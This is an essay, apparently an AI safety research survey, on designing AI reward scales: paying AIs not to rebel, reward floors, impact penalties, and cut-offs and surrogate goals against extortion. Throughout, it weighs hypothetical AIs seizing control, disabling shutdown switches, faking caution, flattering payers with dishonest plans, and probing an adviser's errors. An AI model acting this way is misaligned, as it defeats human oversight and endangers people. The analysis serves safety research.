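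which requires x to be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought rounds this up to $394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, it comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want about 98% of the universe.

More generally, if P is the AI's probability of being paid and S is its probability of a successful rebellion, the payment must exceed (1/α) × ln(P/(P − S)). With S at 50% and P at 95%, $75 is enough.

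### Petty theft and certain victory

A larger α would make the payments even smaller, but also make the AI prefer tiny sums it is almost sure to get. Forethought gives the example of an AI that can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With α at 0.01, cooperating is worth 0.50 and stealing is worth 0.09, so the AI cooperates. With α at 0.1, $10 is already worth most of the maximum. Stealing is then worth 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so the AI steals. It switches at an α of about 0.07.

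There is more room to lower α. At 0.000001, the AI is nearly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it behaves almost like an ordinary maximiser when the stakes are small. The payment needed to prevent the rebellion rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for a superintelligence's work.

No payment is large enough to prevent a rebellion if the AI thinks that people are less likely to pay (P) than the rebellion is to succeed (S), because even the whole universe has a utility of only 1. An AI that is 95% sure of being paid and 99% sure of winning will rebel whatever it is offered. Thornley calculates that even an AI certain of receiving its $800 will rebel once its chance of success exceeds 99.97%.

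This seriously limits any plan that involves superintelligence, and Forethought accepts that. It answers that less powerful AIs will come first, and that people can pay them to reveal their real goals and to work on making later systems safe. These less powerful AIs may include the same system earlier in training, when it has reason to suspect that an apparent chance to take over is a test.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether this removes the warning shots, because AIs that would otherwise have tried to rebel and failed would wait until nobody could stop them. The published reply is that an AI that accepts money to prove its own bad intentions would provide a similar warning without the damage. Thornley adds that people can learn from failed rebellions only if they accept a real risk of a successful one. The reply seems right as long as the AI believes it will be paid. If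 it doesn't, it may neither rebel nor accept the offer, and wait instead.

### The trouble with a satisfied agent

An AI whose utility is already near its maximum is hard to motivate as well as hard to tempt. Suppose people pay it $500 for a plan to make future AIs safe, with a bonus if humanity survives and later approves of the plan. The $500 gives the AI a utility of 0.993 out of a maximum of 1, so the bonus can add at most 0.007. Thornley agrees with a critic that the AI would then avoid any honest advice that carried more than about a 0.7% risk of losing the $500. If an honest plan looked suspicious to the people paying, the AI would write a more flattering one.

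He suggests paying the basic sum almost regardless of the plan's content. Another option is to lower it to $100, which makes the bonus matter more and is still enough to outweigh a 63% chance of successful rebellion. Even so, the arrangement only makes the AI try to keep humanity alive, and it may not know how.

Forethought argues that such preferences are odd but consistent, in reply to the worry that a clever AI might decide they are foolish. The AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the universe. But it maximises expected utility, so nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that together leave it worse off. Many risk-averse agents refuse a favourable bet once but would accept it a thousand times over, which gives them a reason to reconsider the single refusal. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion doesn't have this reason,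 because if it refuses each of a set of independent bets, it also refuses the whole set.

It is less clear that training would produce these preferences. One method in the proposal, Resource Lottery Training, offers the AI choices such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, rewards the choice that fits the intended utility function, and then pays out the winnings. Another, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, adds payments to ordinary training tasks, sized so that the AI's utility rises in proportion to each reward. If each success should add 0.1 to the utility of an AI with α = 0.01, the first success earns $10.54 and the second $11.78, because a dollar is worth less to the AI by then. A tenth success would need an infinite payment, so the trainers must keep the steps small.

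The AI learns nothing about risk from the second method if a task can only end in success or failure, with one reward for each. The best policy is then to make success as likely as possible, whatever the AI's attitude to risk. Many language models train on such tasks. Forethought suggests penalising long answers, which creates intermediate results, or letting the AI bet on its own success. The method also relies on training that maximises the expected return, so dividing rewards by their spread within a group, as GRPO does, would undermine it.

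Nobody can safely test whether the AI would turn down a real chance to take over the world. Forethought proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, and reports early experiments in which language models' caution at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. An AI with ambitious goals might also fake caution until it is free to act. Forethought thinks this is less likely than with other training targets, because caution about money is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can plan such a deception. Caution about money also protects people from many bad goals at once, since an AI that wants paperclips can be as cautious with money as one that wants staples. These are reasonable arguments for trying the approach, but they are guesses about how future training will go.

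### Losses below zero

So far the worst outcome for the AI has been having no money, which has a utility of 0. If the AI cares only about its own wealth and can't fall into debt, no outcome is worse than that. It can then lose at most 1 unit of utility, and a disaster that leaves its salary untouched doesn't lower its utility at all. In the terms used here, the AI is danger-oblivious, even if it is cautious about its pay.

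But an AI may want money only as a means to something else, whose value can fall far below zero. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. Each dollar buys one blue paperclip or prevents one red one, and the AI applies the same utility function to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. An outcome with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. Even a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome lowers expected utility by 4.85, and no quantity of blue paperclips can add more than 1, so the AI would rather have nothing than take the gamble.

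Such an AI is extremely danger-aware, but Forethought argues that it usually wouldn't seize power to prevent catastrophes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear, and that only a successful rebellion could prevent this. As before, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and an AI that cooperates has a 51% chance of being paid. If it cooperates and receives its $394, it can make 394 blue paperclips to partly offset the red ones.

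| | Rebel | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 2,000 red and no blue | 10% | 9.8% |
| Chance of 2,000 red and 394 blue | 0% | 10.2% |
| Expected utility | about −48.517 million | about −48.509 million |

Cooperation doubles the total chance of catastrophe but still has slightly higher expected utility. The utility function is so steep at losses this large that 394 blue paperclips remove about 98% of the loss. The AI therefore mainly tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe with no blue paperclips to reduce the loss.

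The argument depends on the money still being useful when the catastrophe happens. If the payment did nothing to offset the red paperclips, cooperating would be worth about −97 million, and the AI would rebel. The AI therefore has to use the payment in a way that a later catastrophe can't undo, which Thornley calls banking. He considers an AI whose honest advice would still leave a 99% chance of catastrophe, while rebelling would leave a 50% chance. The AI gives the advice only if it thinks it has at least a 49.5% chance of banking its pay. He thinks most goals allow banking. Even an AI that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 could launch some into space.

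One critic described a war whose winner decides whether red paperclips fill the universe or don't exist at all. Small sums of money wouldn't affect the outcome, so money would be almost worthless to the AI until it had nearly enough to win, when each extra dollar would become extremely valuable. Thornley agrees that an AI with these beliefs would not be cautious about money. He replies that even a fairly small probability that money could make the catastrophe less bad would make an AI cautious again, and that few AIs would rule this out. He is probably right about paperclips, but it is harder to see how $394 would help if the AI's idea of catastrophe is the death of everyone in a city.

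An AI that cares only about human welfare might also refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because the instruction adds a tiny chance of a terrible future. Forethought admits that such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Paying the AI reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the AI is 90% sure that it could receive and use its pay during a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that make a catastrophe up to about 10 times as likely. It would have to be 99.9% sure to accept a thousandfold increase, which an ordinary instruction could easily cause when the original risk is very small.

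Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this utility function with the goal of maximising welfare. It prefers an AI that follows instructions within fixed constraints. For that AI, a catastrophe would mean its own outrageous disobedience, which it can avoid by doing as it is told. But it would then weigh its own misconduct very heavily and give hardly any weight to a flood it did not cause.

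## Stopping a catastrophe that humans cannot stop

If people can't stop a catastrophe by themselves, keeping a superintelligence from helping could let it happen. But the superintelligence may not need a very low reward floor to have a reason to help. Vanessa Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) proves that an agent whose rewards never fall below zero can avert a catastrophe that its adviser would almost certainly fail to avert.

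### An adviser who needs help

In delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), the agent at each step either acts or hands the decision to an adviser, usually a person, and watches what the adviser does. It needs an adviser because some mistakes, called traps, permanently reduce the long-term reward it can get. By watching a careful adviser, it can learn which actions are safe without falling into a trap.

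Earlier versions made strong assumptions about the adviser. In Kosoy's first setting, the adviser had to be more likely to choose the best action than any other. A later version required the adviser to be "locally sane", meaning that it never takes an action that loses long-term value. When a catastrophe is approaching and could strike at any moment, every wasted step risks a permanent loss, so a locally sane adviser has to take the best possible action every time. An adviser that good could stop the catastrophe without the agent.

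The 2017 version sorts situations into three kinds and sets a different standard for each:

| Situation | What the adviser must do |
|---|---|
| Safe: the threat is over | Stay safe, never lose long-term value, and take the best action with a probability above ε |
| Dangerous: a catastrophe is impending | Meet a similar standard, but with allowance for a probability δ of disaster or a blunder at each step |
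| Corrupt: the agent can't trust its rewards or its adviser | Nothing |

The allowance in dangerous situations lets the adviser wander without making progress, as long as it hardly ever does anything disastrous and sometimes takes the right step. *New paper* (2019), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the stricter assumptions about the adviser don't support this kind of result.

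The agent in the proof starts with several hypotheses about how the world works. Like Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent, it uses Thompson sampling, and it draws a new hypothesis after a fixed number of steps. It delegates before taking any action that it can't yet tell is safe. It drops hypotheses that have become very improbable and hypotheses whose plans call for unsafe actions.

### The regret bound

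Kosoy measures the agent's performance by its regret, the gap between the expected return of the best possible policy and that of the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the cases of most interest, the regret is at most a constant times

δ × τ^(1/4) / α^(3/4)

- δ is the chance of disaster at each dangerous step.
- τ (tau) is the average number of steps that the best policy needs to reach safety.
- α is 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent looks roughly 1/α steps ahead, which is its horizon.

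The formula comes from the proof, in which learning takes up about (τα)^(1/4) of the agent's horizon. Multiplying this fraction by the horizon, 1/α, gives the number of extra steps the agent may spend in danger, and each of those steps carries a risk of δ.

Suppose the horizon is a trillion steps, the best policy needs 10,000 steps to reach safety, and a catastrophe strikes once in 100 billion steps on average. If nobody does anything, the chance of getting through the whole horizon is about 1 in 22,000. The agent spends about 10 billion steps, or 1% of the horizon, learning, and the formula gives a regret of 0.1. That figure ignores the constant, which Kosoy doesn't calculate and could be large. The simplified formula also applies only if a catastrophe would probably strike well within the horizon and the best policy needs only a small fraction of the horizon to reach safety.

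### A code that the adviser can recognise but not find

Kosoy's example works like a keypad with a secret code of n binary digits. The agent can type 0, type 1 or erase the last digit, and every keystroke carries a risk δ of catastrophe. Once the agent has entered n digits, pressing either digit submits them. The right code ends the danger for good, and a wrong one causes the catastrophe at once. The reward is 1 per step until a catastrophe and 0 forever afterwards.

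The adviser presses keys at random until the code is full. If the code is wrong, the adviser submits it with a small probability δ and otherwise erases a digit. If the code is right, the adviser submits it with a much higher probability ε. So the adviser can recognise the right code, somewhat unreliably, but can find it only by chance.

When n is 40, there are about 1.1 trillion codes. Kosoy makes δ proportional to 1/n⁵, which here is about one in 100 million. The adviser therefore gets an average of about 100 million keystrokes before the disaster, and its chance of even typing the right code is below 1 in 10,000.

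Now suppose the agent has narrowed the code down to 1,000 candidates. It can type each candidate and then let the adviser decide whether to submit it, so the agent never has to submit a code on its own judgement. If ε is 0.1, delegating 44 times gives about a 99% chance that the adviser submits the right code when it comes up. Working through all the candidates takes about 170,000 keystrokes and carries a total catastrophe risk of about 0.2%.

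Kosoy shows that as the code gets longer, the adviser's chance of catastrophe tends to 1 and the agent's tends to 0. The agent's guaranteed bound shrinks slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/4), so a code 10,000 times as long makes the bound only ten times smaller.

The agent succeeds because it has a short list of possible codes and the adviser can tell when one of them is right. An agent that had to consider all 1.1 trillion codes would gain little from the adviser's help. In the theorem, the number of possible worlds stays fixed as the code grows longer, which means Kosoy assumes the agent's superior knowledge. She adds that the result extends to agents that consider infinitely many possible worlds, but the guarantee then depends on the probability the agent initially assigned to the true world.

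Most work on delegation has a more modest goal than stopping catastrophes that humans cannot stop. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that asks a mentor what to do and applies the answer to similar situations. The agent should avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, which is a useful guarantee if the mentor is safe. But a mentor with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe each day has only about a 0.004% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 days, so an agent that only matches this mentor would almost certainly fail to prevent one.

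### What the theorem assumes

The keypad agent has no negative rewards, but a catastrophe would still greatly reduce its return. In Kosoy's example, α is proportional to 1/n⁶, so when n is 40 the agent looks about 4 billion steps ahead. A catastrophe would take away a reward of 1 on each of those steps. To protect people, a superintelligence therefore needs a large gap between its ordinary return and its return after a catastrophe, but it does not literally need large negative rewards.

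Without that gap, the theorem offers little protection. If the catastrophe destroys a city but leaves most of the agent's work unaffected, it might lower the agent's reward only from 1 to 0.99. The agent could then let it happen every time with a regret of only 0.01.

A lower floor would strengthen the guarantee against catastrophes in that case, but weaken it for everyday work. Suppose the designer scores the city's destruction at −99 per step. On Kosoy's scale from 0 to 1, the catastrophe then counts as 0, and ordinary rewards lie between 0.99 and 1. A regret of at most 0.01 means that the agent adds no more than about one percentage point to the chance of an immediate catastrophe. But an agent could also meet that bound while earning no ordinary reward at all.

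The assumptions about traps are more worrying. The adviser must almost never enter one, even in a crisis it doesn't understand, and must also take the best action with probability at least ε. The second requirement is plausible if each action is a keystroke, since anyone might type the next letter of a brilliant plan, but much less plausible if the right action is a laboratory procedure that no human would think of trying.

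Kosoy also assumes that the agent can reach a state in which no remaining catastrophe requires its help. The adviser would have to endorse the transition to that state, and the transition must not destroy much of value. Kosoy considers this assumption reasonably realistic, and notes that the transition could involve the agent creating other agents and destroying itself. The assumption seems to fit the case of deflecting an asteroid. But if the danger is a weapon that anyone could build again next year, a safe state may require permanent control over what people do, and a sensible adviser might never endorse that.

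Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent's rewards are correct except in corrupt states, so Kosoy's agent has the goals its designers intended.

### Saving humanity as high-impact work

Alex Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) starts from the opposite assumption, that the agent's goal probably leaves out things people care about. Turner's remedy is to penalise every large effect, good or bad. His method, attainable utility preservation, works as follows:

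1. The designer gives the agent a collection of other goals, each scored from 0 to 1. They needn't be goals that anyone holds.
2. For each possible action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals afterwards, and how well it could achieve them if it did nothing.
3. The average size of the difference is the action's penalty. Gains in ability count as much as losses, so the agent pays for acquiring power as well as for destroying things.
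4. The agent divides the penalty by the effect of some trivial act, such as making one paperclip, multiplied by a budget that the designer sets. It subtracts the result from its own utility, which also lies between 0 and 1.

Doing nothing has no penalty and a utility of at least 0. Since no action can bring a utility above 1, the agent never takes an action with a scaled penalty above 1. In one of Turner's examples, the agent is 95% sure that people are about to switch it off. Disabling the switch would greatly increase its ability to achieve other goals, so the scaled penalty is 1.9. Even if disabling the switch let the agent achieve its own goal perfectly, the action would score 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, so the agent lets people switch it off. Turner told a reader that the method penalises seizing control more than submitting to confinement, because it compares actions with what would happen if the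 agent did nothing.

This protection depends on a floor of 0. Suppose the agent believes a disaster will follow its shutdown, and values that disaster at −10. Doing nothing is then worth about −9.5 and disabling the switch may be worth −0.9, so the agent disables the switch. With a floor of −L, only a penalty greater than L + 1 is certain to rule out an action. A designer who gave Turner's agent a floor of −1,000,000 would have to make the penalties about a million times larger, and the agent could then do almost nothing useful.

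In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that Turner's agent would have to stand by if a natural disaster was about to wipe out humanity, because stopping the disaster would have too large an effect. Turner replied that a low-impact agent isn't meant for high-impact work like saving humanity. He suggested using such an agent to answer technical questions, so that people could design another agent to deal with disasters.

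The critic still objected that preventing a disaster seemed a different kind of act from causing one, and that a rule to keep the world roughly as it used to be would let an agent prevent disasters without any knowledge of human values. The critic also argued that the agent wouldn't even warn people about a disaster if the warning would enable them to stop it. Turner disagreed, saying that the agent would prevent disasters that didn't threaten its own operation. The critic answered that people who can control the agent affect what it can achieve, so saving their lives has a large impact by the agent's own measure. The critic's example was an earthquake in California that hits the engineers who supervise the agent. Turner accepted this argument for very large disasters, and said he had been thinking of a remote, local one.

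Turner's division of labour is reasonable if there is time to build the other agent, which there would not be if the disaster were a week away. It also leaves open what reward scale that agent should have. A comment on Turner's *Best Reasons for Pessimism About Impact Measures* describes a situation where low impact would be exactly what people need. In it, people could build an AI that transforms the world but have all decided not to, and they mainly fear doing so by accident. The commenter thinks this situation is quite unlikely.

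### Does a floor keep an unfit agent out of the job?

The critic also worried about accidents while an agent is still learning. Turner proposed keeping less able agents away from opportunities to do anything drastic. He argued that by the time an agent can deliberately plan something with a huge impact, it will understand the world well enough to foresee the consequences. The critic thought this was a good point but expected even a good agent to make at least one error if it ran for long enough.

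This is the fitness version of the argument about roles, except that in Turner's form people themselves keep the agent out of the job. A shallow floor does not prevent people from installing an unfit agent.

Testing might even lead a company to choose an unfit agent. Suppose a company tests two agents in 500 trials, each offering the shortcut from the first section, with a gain of 1 and a 0.001 risk of disaster. The agent with a floor of −100 takes every shortcut and has a 61% chance of finishing with 500 points and no disaster. The agent with a floor of −10,000 refuses every shortcut and gets no points. A company that looks only at the results will probably choose the reckless agent. To avoid this, the testers must know the risk of each shortcut and count taking it as a failure.

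A more basic problem with using the floor as a signal of ability is that it shows how heavily an agent weighs losses, not how well it predicts or prevents them. A floor could indicate ability only if designers reliably gave shallow floors to weak agents, but designers who can identify weak agents can keep them out of dangerous jobs directly. The case for shallow floors therefore fails as an argument about fitness.

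### When would an agent seize control?

The argument about motives is stronger. Suppose an agent would lose 1,000 in ordinary rewards by seizing control of a vital system, and that it counts a catastrophe as −1,000,000. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points raises its expected reward by 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, so any larger reduction justifies the seizure. If the agent counts the catastrophe as −100, even lowering the risk from 100% to zero raises its expected reward by only 100, so no reduction in risk justifies the seizure.

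These thresholds become dangerous when the agent misjudges itself. Suppose that taking control would in fact make no difference to the risk, but that the agent's estimate of the reduction has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The last column shows how often it would seize control for nothing:

| Value of the catastrophe | Reduction in risk that justifies seizure | Chance of a pointless seizure |
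|---|---|---|
| −1,000,000 | over 0.1 points | 42% |
| −100,000 | over 1 point | 2.3% |
| −10,000 | over 10 points | practically zero |
| −100 | none is enough | zero |

A shallow floor on negative rewards therefore restrains an overconfident agent, but it also stops one whose confidence is justified. When the agent alone can remove a 5% risk of catastrophe, it will do so if the floor is −100,000 but not if it is −10,000.

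The restraint is also weaker if the floor of −100 applies to each step of a lasting catastrophe. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is then −10,000, and a reduction of more than 10 points justifies the seizure.

A shallow floor also makes an agent more willing to risk a catastrophe to gain control for its own benefit. Suppose control would give the agent a reward of 2,000. An attempt to gain it reduces the agent's reward by 1,000, succeeds 60% of the time, and has a 10% chance of setting off a catastrophe, for example by starting a war. If the catastrophe has a reward of −100, the expected reward of the attempt is 1,200 − 1,000 − 10 = 190, so the agent goes ahead. If the catastrophe has a reward of −1,000,000, the expected reward is −99,800, so the agent doesn't. A deeper floor therefore gives an agent a reason not to seize control recklessly for gain, although it also gives the agent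 a reason to seize control to protect people.

A designer can remove the agent's motive to seize control and keep its caution by penalizing the seizure itself. If the penalty for taking control is 1,000,000, no reduction in risk can make it worthwhile for an agent that counts the catastrophe as −1,000,000. The same agent still refuses the risky shortcut and still gives up a little reward for safeguards. A shallow floor on negative rewards would remove the motive too, but it would also remove all of that caution.

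It is hard to define "taking control" so that a clever agent can't find a way round the definition. Turner's penalty attempts this without listing forbidden acts. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that power-seeking now seemed to him the worst part of goal-directed behaviour, and that he would present the idea as penalising an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. This penalty directly addresses the motive for taking control, but it also blocks a seizure of control that would have saved everyone.

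### Deeper floors for more capable agents

One way to accommodate both arguments is to make the floor deeper for more capable agents, so that a superintelligence has a much deeper floor than a weak agent. The figures for pointless seizures somewhat support this. Suppose the designer wants the agent to seize control only if its estimate of the probability of catastrophe is at least twice its typical error. If that error is 0.5 percentage points and seizing control loses 1,000 units of reward, the floor must be −100,000. An agent whose estimates are ten times as accurate could have a floor of −1,000,000 with no more false alarms.

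But a more capable agent can probably also take control while losing less reward. If taking control lowers its reward by 10 instead of 1,000, an agent with a floor of −1,000,000 will do so to reduce the probability of catastrophe by just over 0.001 percentage points. To keep the original threshold, the floor would have to be 100 times shallower. Greater ability can therefore require a deeper or shallower floor, depending on whether the agent's accuracy or its power grows faster.

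This section has so far assumed that the agent means well. Tests of ability don't reveal an agent's goals, and those goals determine which outcome it ranks worst. If a superintelligence regards being replaced as the worst possible outcome, a reward floor of −1,000,000 gives it an overwhelming reason to prevent that.

A rough calculation shows when a deep floor is better than a shallow one. Let r be the probability of catastrophe if the agent does nothing, and m the probability that its goals are wrong. With a shallow floor, the agent does nothing, so the chance of catastrophe is r. With a deep floor, it takes control, then removes the danger if its goals are right or causes an equally bad catastrophe if they are wrong, so the chance is m. The deep floor is therefore better only if m is less than r.

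For a 5% danger, a 10% chance of wrong goals is enough to make the shallow floor the better choice. For a 50% danger, the deep floor is better unless the agent's goals are more likely to be wrong than right. The strongest case for a danger-aware superintelligence is a disaster that people will probably not survive without help. The calculation also assumes that both catastrophes are equally bad. If the danger is a flood in one city and a hostile takeover would be 1,000 times worse, m has to be below r/1,000 for the deep floor to be better.

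The calculation overstates the disadvantage of the deep floor, because an agent with wrong goals might take control for gain whatever its floor. If it would do so 90% of the time even with a shallow floor, the deep floor is better against a 5% danger as long as m is below about 34%. The more certain we are that a superintelligence with wrong goals would take control anyway, the less we lose by making it danger-aware.

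An agent that works through an adviser, like Kosoy's, does not need to take control. But her adviser makes errors at a fixed rate, and an agent with the wrong goals would search for them. If one harmful proposal in a million would fool the adviser, an agent that considers ten million of them before submitting one can expect to find about ten that the adviser would accept.

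## Threats against an agent that weighs large losses

An agent that would give up a lot to prevent a catastrophe may also give up a lot to someone who threatens to cause one. Suppose an agent's utility is 0, and a threatener demands something worth 50 to the agent and threatens to cause an outcome worth −10,000 if the agent refuses. The agent believes that there is a 1% chance the threatener would carry out the threat, and that giving in would remove the danger.

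| | Give in | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on losses | −50 | 0.01 × −10,000 = −100 | Give in |
| Losses stop at −1,000 | −50 | 0.01 × −1,000 = −10 | Refuse |

This argument for a shallower floor applies even to a competent agent with the right goals, and it is strongest against agents with very steep utility functions. For example, Forethought's paperclip AI would give up all of its $394 to avoid a one-in-nine-million chance that somebody makes 2,000 red paperclips.

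### Cutting off the scale

In *Change utility, reduce extortion*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes a limit designed for this problem. He imagines a well-designed AI whose utility function U has no upper or lower bound, so another AI could threaten it with unlimited harm. He suggests finding a level z that U would never fall below "naturally" or "realistically". Incompetence or indifference must not be enough to push U below z, so some AI would have to do it deliberately. The designers must also be confident that U is very unlikely to fall that low by chance, or because an AI simply wants to minimise U.

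They then replace U with

U′ = max(U, z)

which equals U above the cut-off and stays at z for everything worse. (Armstrong writes the second term as U(z), meaning the utility at that level.)

An asteroid strike that kills everyone could happen without anyone causing it, so z has to lie below the value of that outcome. This makes the cut-off much less drastic than the reward clipping in Atari games. The agent still weighs natural disasters at their full size, and ignores only the differences between outcomes that are worse than any natural disaster.

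With z at −1,000 and the threat's credibility at 1%, the agent will give up at most 10, down from 100. To extract 50, the threatener now needs a credibility above 5%, up from 0.5%. An agent that finds the threat 10% credible will still give up the 50. Armstrong calls the method a crude hack that reduces the impact of extortion without eliminating it. Its main benefit is that a threatener gains no leverage by preparing an outcome worse than −1,000, so carrying out the threat should do less harm.

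That benefit depends on the threatener knowing about the cut-off. If it doesn't know, it may threaten −10,000 and carry out the threat when the agent refuses. By the designers' original standard, the agent in the table has then accepted an expected loss of 100 to save 50.

The flat part of U′ causes another problem. Armstrong points out that an agent below z still wants to get back above it. But worse outcomes no longer lower U′, so the agent would accept a 99% chance of −10,000 in exchange for a 1% chance of −999.

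### Keeping the order of worse outcomes

Armstrong offers a second function, U″, for designers who want the agent to go on preferring bad outcomes to even worse ones. He draws it as a graph, but one formula with the properties he describes is

- U″ = U when U is at least z − 1
- U″ = z − 1 + 1/(z − U) when U is below z − 1

With z at −1,000, this gives:

| True utility U | U′ | U″ |
|---|---|---|
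| −500 | −500 | −500 |
| −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| −1,001 | −1,000 | −1,001 |
| −1,002 | −1,000 | −1,000.5 |
| −10,000 | −1,000 | −1,000.9999 |

Among outcomes below −1,001, the agent still prefers the less terrible ones. But U″ is lowest at −1,001, so the agent most wants to avoid that outcome. A threatener who wants the most leverage will therefore threaten exactly −1,001, one unit below the cut-off, because the agent would be slightly less averse to anything worse. Under U′, the threatener has no reason to threaten −1,000 rather than −10,000 unless the milder outcome is easier to arrange.

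Armstrong admits that the function is "weird around z" but argues that the agent would almost certainly never get there by accident. This could still be dangerous if a threatener carried out its threat, because an agent at −1,001 would rather be at −10,000 and so would have a reason to make things worse. Any function whose single lowest point is at z − 1 has this flaw. Designers could raise the values below that point to give the threatener a stronger reason to stop at −1,001, but this would also give the agent a stronger reason to go past it.

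### Threatening to take gains away

One objection in the comments on Armstrong's post is that a threatener could let the agent reach a very high utility and then threaten to take it away, without needing to push the agent below zero. Suppose the agent has reached 100,000. Even with a cut-off at −1,000, a threat to bring it down to that level is a threat to remove 101,000 utility. At a credibility of 0.01, the expected loss from refusing is 1,010, which is more than the 50 demanded, so the agent gives in.

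This objection is right that the threatener's leverage depends on how far the agent's utility can fall, not on where the cut-off is. The commenter notes, though, that an agent with such high utility might be better able to resist. Armstrong's claim about the worst outcomes still holds, because the threatener still has no reason to prepare anything far below the cut-off.

Another comment concerns gains the agent doesn't have yet. If utility has no upper bound, a threat to stop the agent from ever passing some level could be as persuasive as a threat of unlimited punishment. The commenter suggests an upper limit on utility. In the example, a ceiling of 4,000 would leave the agent at most 5,000 to lose, so it would have no reason to give up more than 50. Armstrong replies that people would like the unlimited gains, and that a ceiling would almost guarantee they never get them. This doesn't answer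 the threat, so designers have to choose between keeping unlimited gains possible and limiting the threat.

The last suggestion is that an agent might keep its own growth below some level b if it expects a threat once it reaches b. Armstrong answers that the agent needn't change its values to do this, because it can stay below b until it is sure the threatener can't interfere. He seems to be right that ordinary planning is enough. However, people would lose the gains that the agent puts off, even if nobody ever makes the threat.

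### Giving the threatener a harmless target

Another approach keeps the scale the same and changes what a threatener targets. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with reducing suffering, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published the idea the following year and coined the term "surrogate goals".

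Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice therefore changes her utility function so that she also wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. If she cares enough about this, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere rather than killing her.

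Suppose the agent from the first example gives such a sphere a utility of −10,000, and the threatener switches to it. At a credibility of 0.01, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Demand of 50 | Demand of 150 | Loss by the original goals if the threatener acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Gives in | Refuses | 10,000 |
| Cut-off at −1,000 | Refuses | Refuses | About 1,000, if the threatener adapts to the cut-off |
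| Surrogate goal | Gives in | Refuses | 0 |

Unlike the cut-off, the surrogate goal doesn't save resources, but it removes all the harm when a threat goes wrong and doesn't change how the agent weighs natural disasters.

Baumann sets out several requirements:

- **The new goal must not distract the agent.** A platinum sphere of that exact size hardly ever occurs, so Alice can normally ignore it. She could also care about spheres only when somebody makes them to carry out a threat, but then she must be able to tell threats from ordinary trade.
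- **Threats against the old goal must not also hit the new one.** If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would serve Bob twice over. Bob might also threatens both goals to raise the stakes. Baumann suggests making larger spheres worse without limit, so that Bob can raise the stakes with more platinum.
- **The threatener must believe in it.** Once Alice has the goal, she has a reason to hide it, so it is easier to announce the change beforehand. Designers could also build the goal into an AI from the start and let others inspect it.
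- **Threats should become neither more nor less attractive.** If they become more attractive, Alice will face more of them. If they become less attractive, a threatener may punish her for the change, and the punishment would target her original goals.

Armstrong's cut-off is risky by the last test because it reduces what a threatener can extract. Baumann mentions the cut-off but leaves a comparison for later research.

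### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with three versions of a threat. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on negative advertising, to burn $100, or to spend $100 on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas. A model with the right surrogate goal should give in to the burning threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the advertising threat, and to the pizza threat no more often than before.

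The simplest method was a prompt that explained the goal. Another was fine-tuning, or training the model on example responses. In a three-step method, the model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation. Each step was a separate conversation, so the model that responded never saw that the original threat was harmless. The researchers also tried this method with a model fine-tuned for translation.

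Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. The researchers used 1,216 scenarios without threats to check whether the models had started to prevent money-burning in general. The three-step method changed behaviour by about 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning by about 9%. The simple prompt changed it by more than 10% when the model answered without reasoning first.

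These results show that a developer can install the goal fairly precisely in a simple setting. The experiment used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, Bob's agent might respond to negative advertisements by running its own, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiment also didn't include a threatener who could choose its target, and the scheme depends on that choice.

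### Why a threatener might ignore the decoy

The threatener may know something that makes the original goal a better target. Suppose the designers think that killing Alice and making the sphere would cost Bob the same, but Bob knows that the sphere would cost him more. He will then threaten to kill Alice. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann suggests making the surrogate goal more attractive to threaten. If the agent gives the sphere a utility of −12,000 instead of −10,000, it will pay up to 120 at a credibility of 0.01, instead of 100. This weakens the agent's bargaining position but makes it more likely that the threat will be deflected to the sphere. Baumann later modeled this problem mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019).

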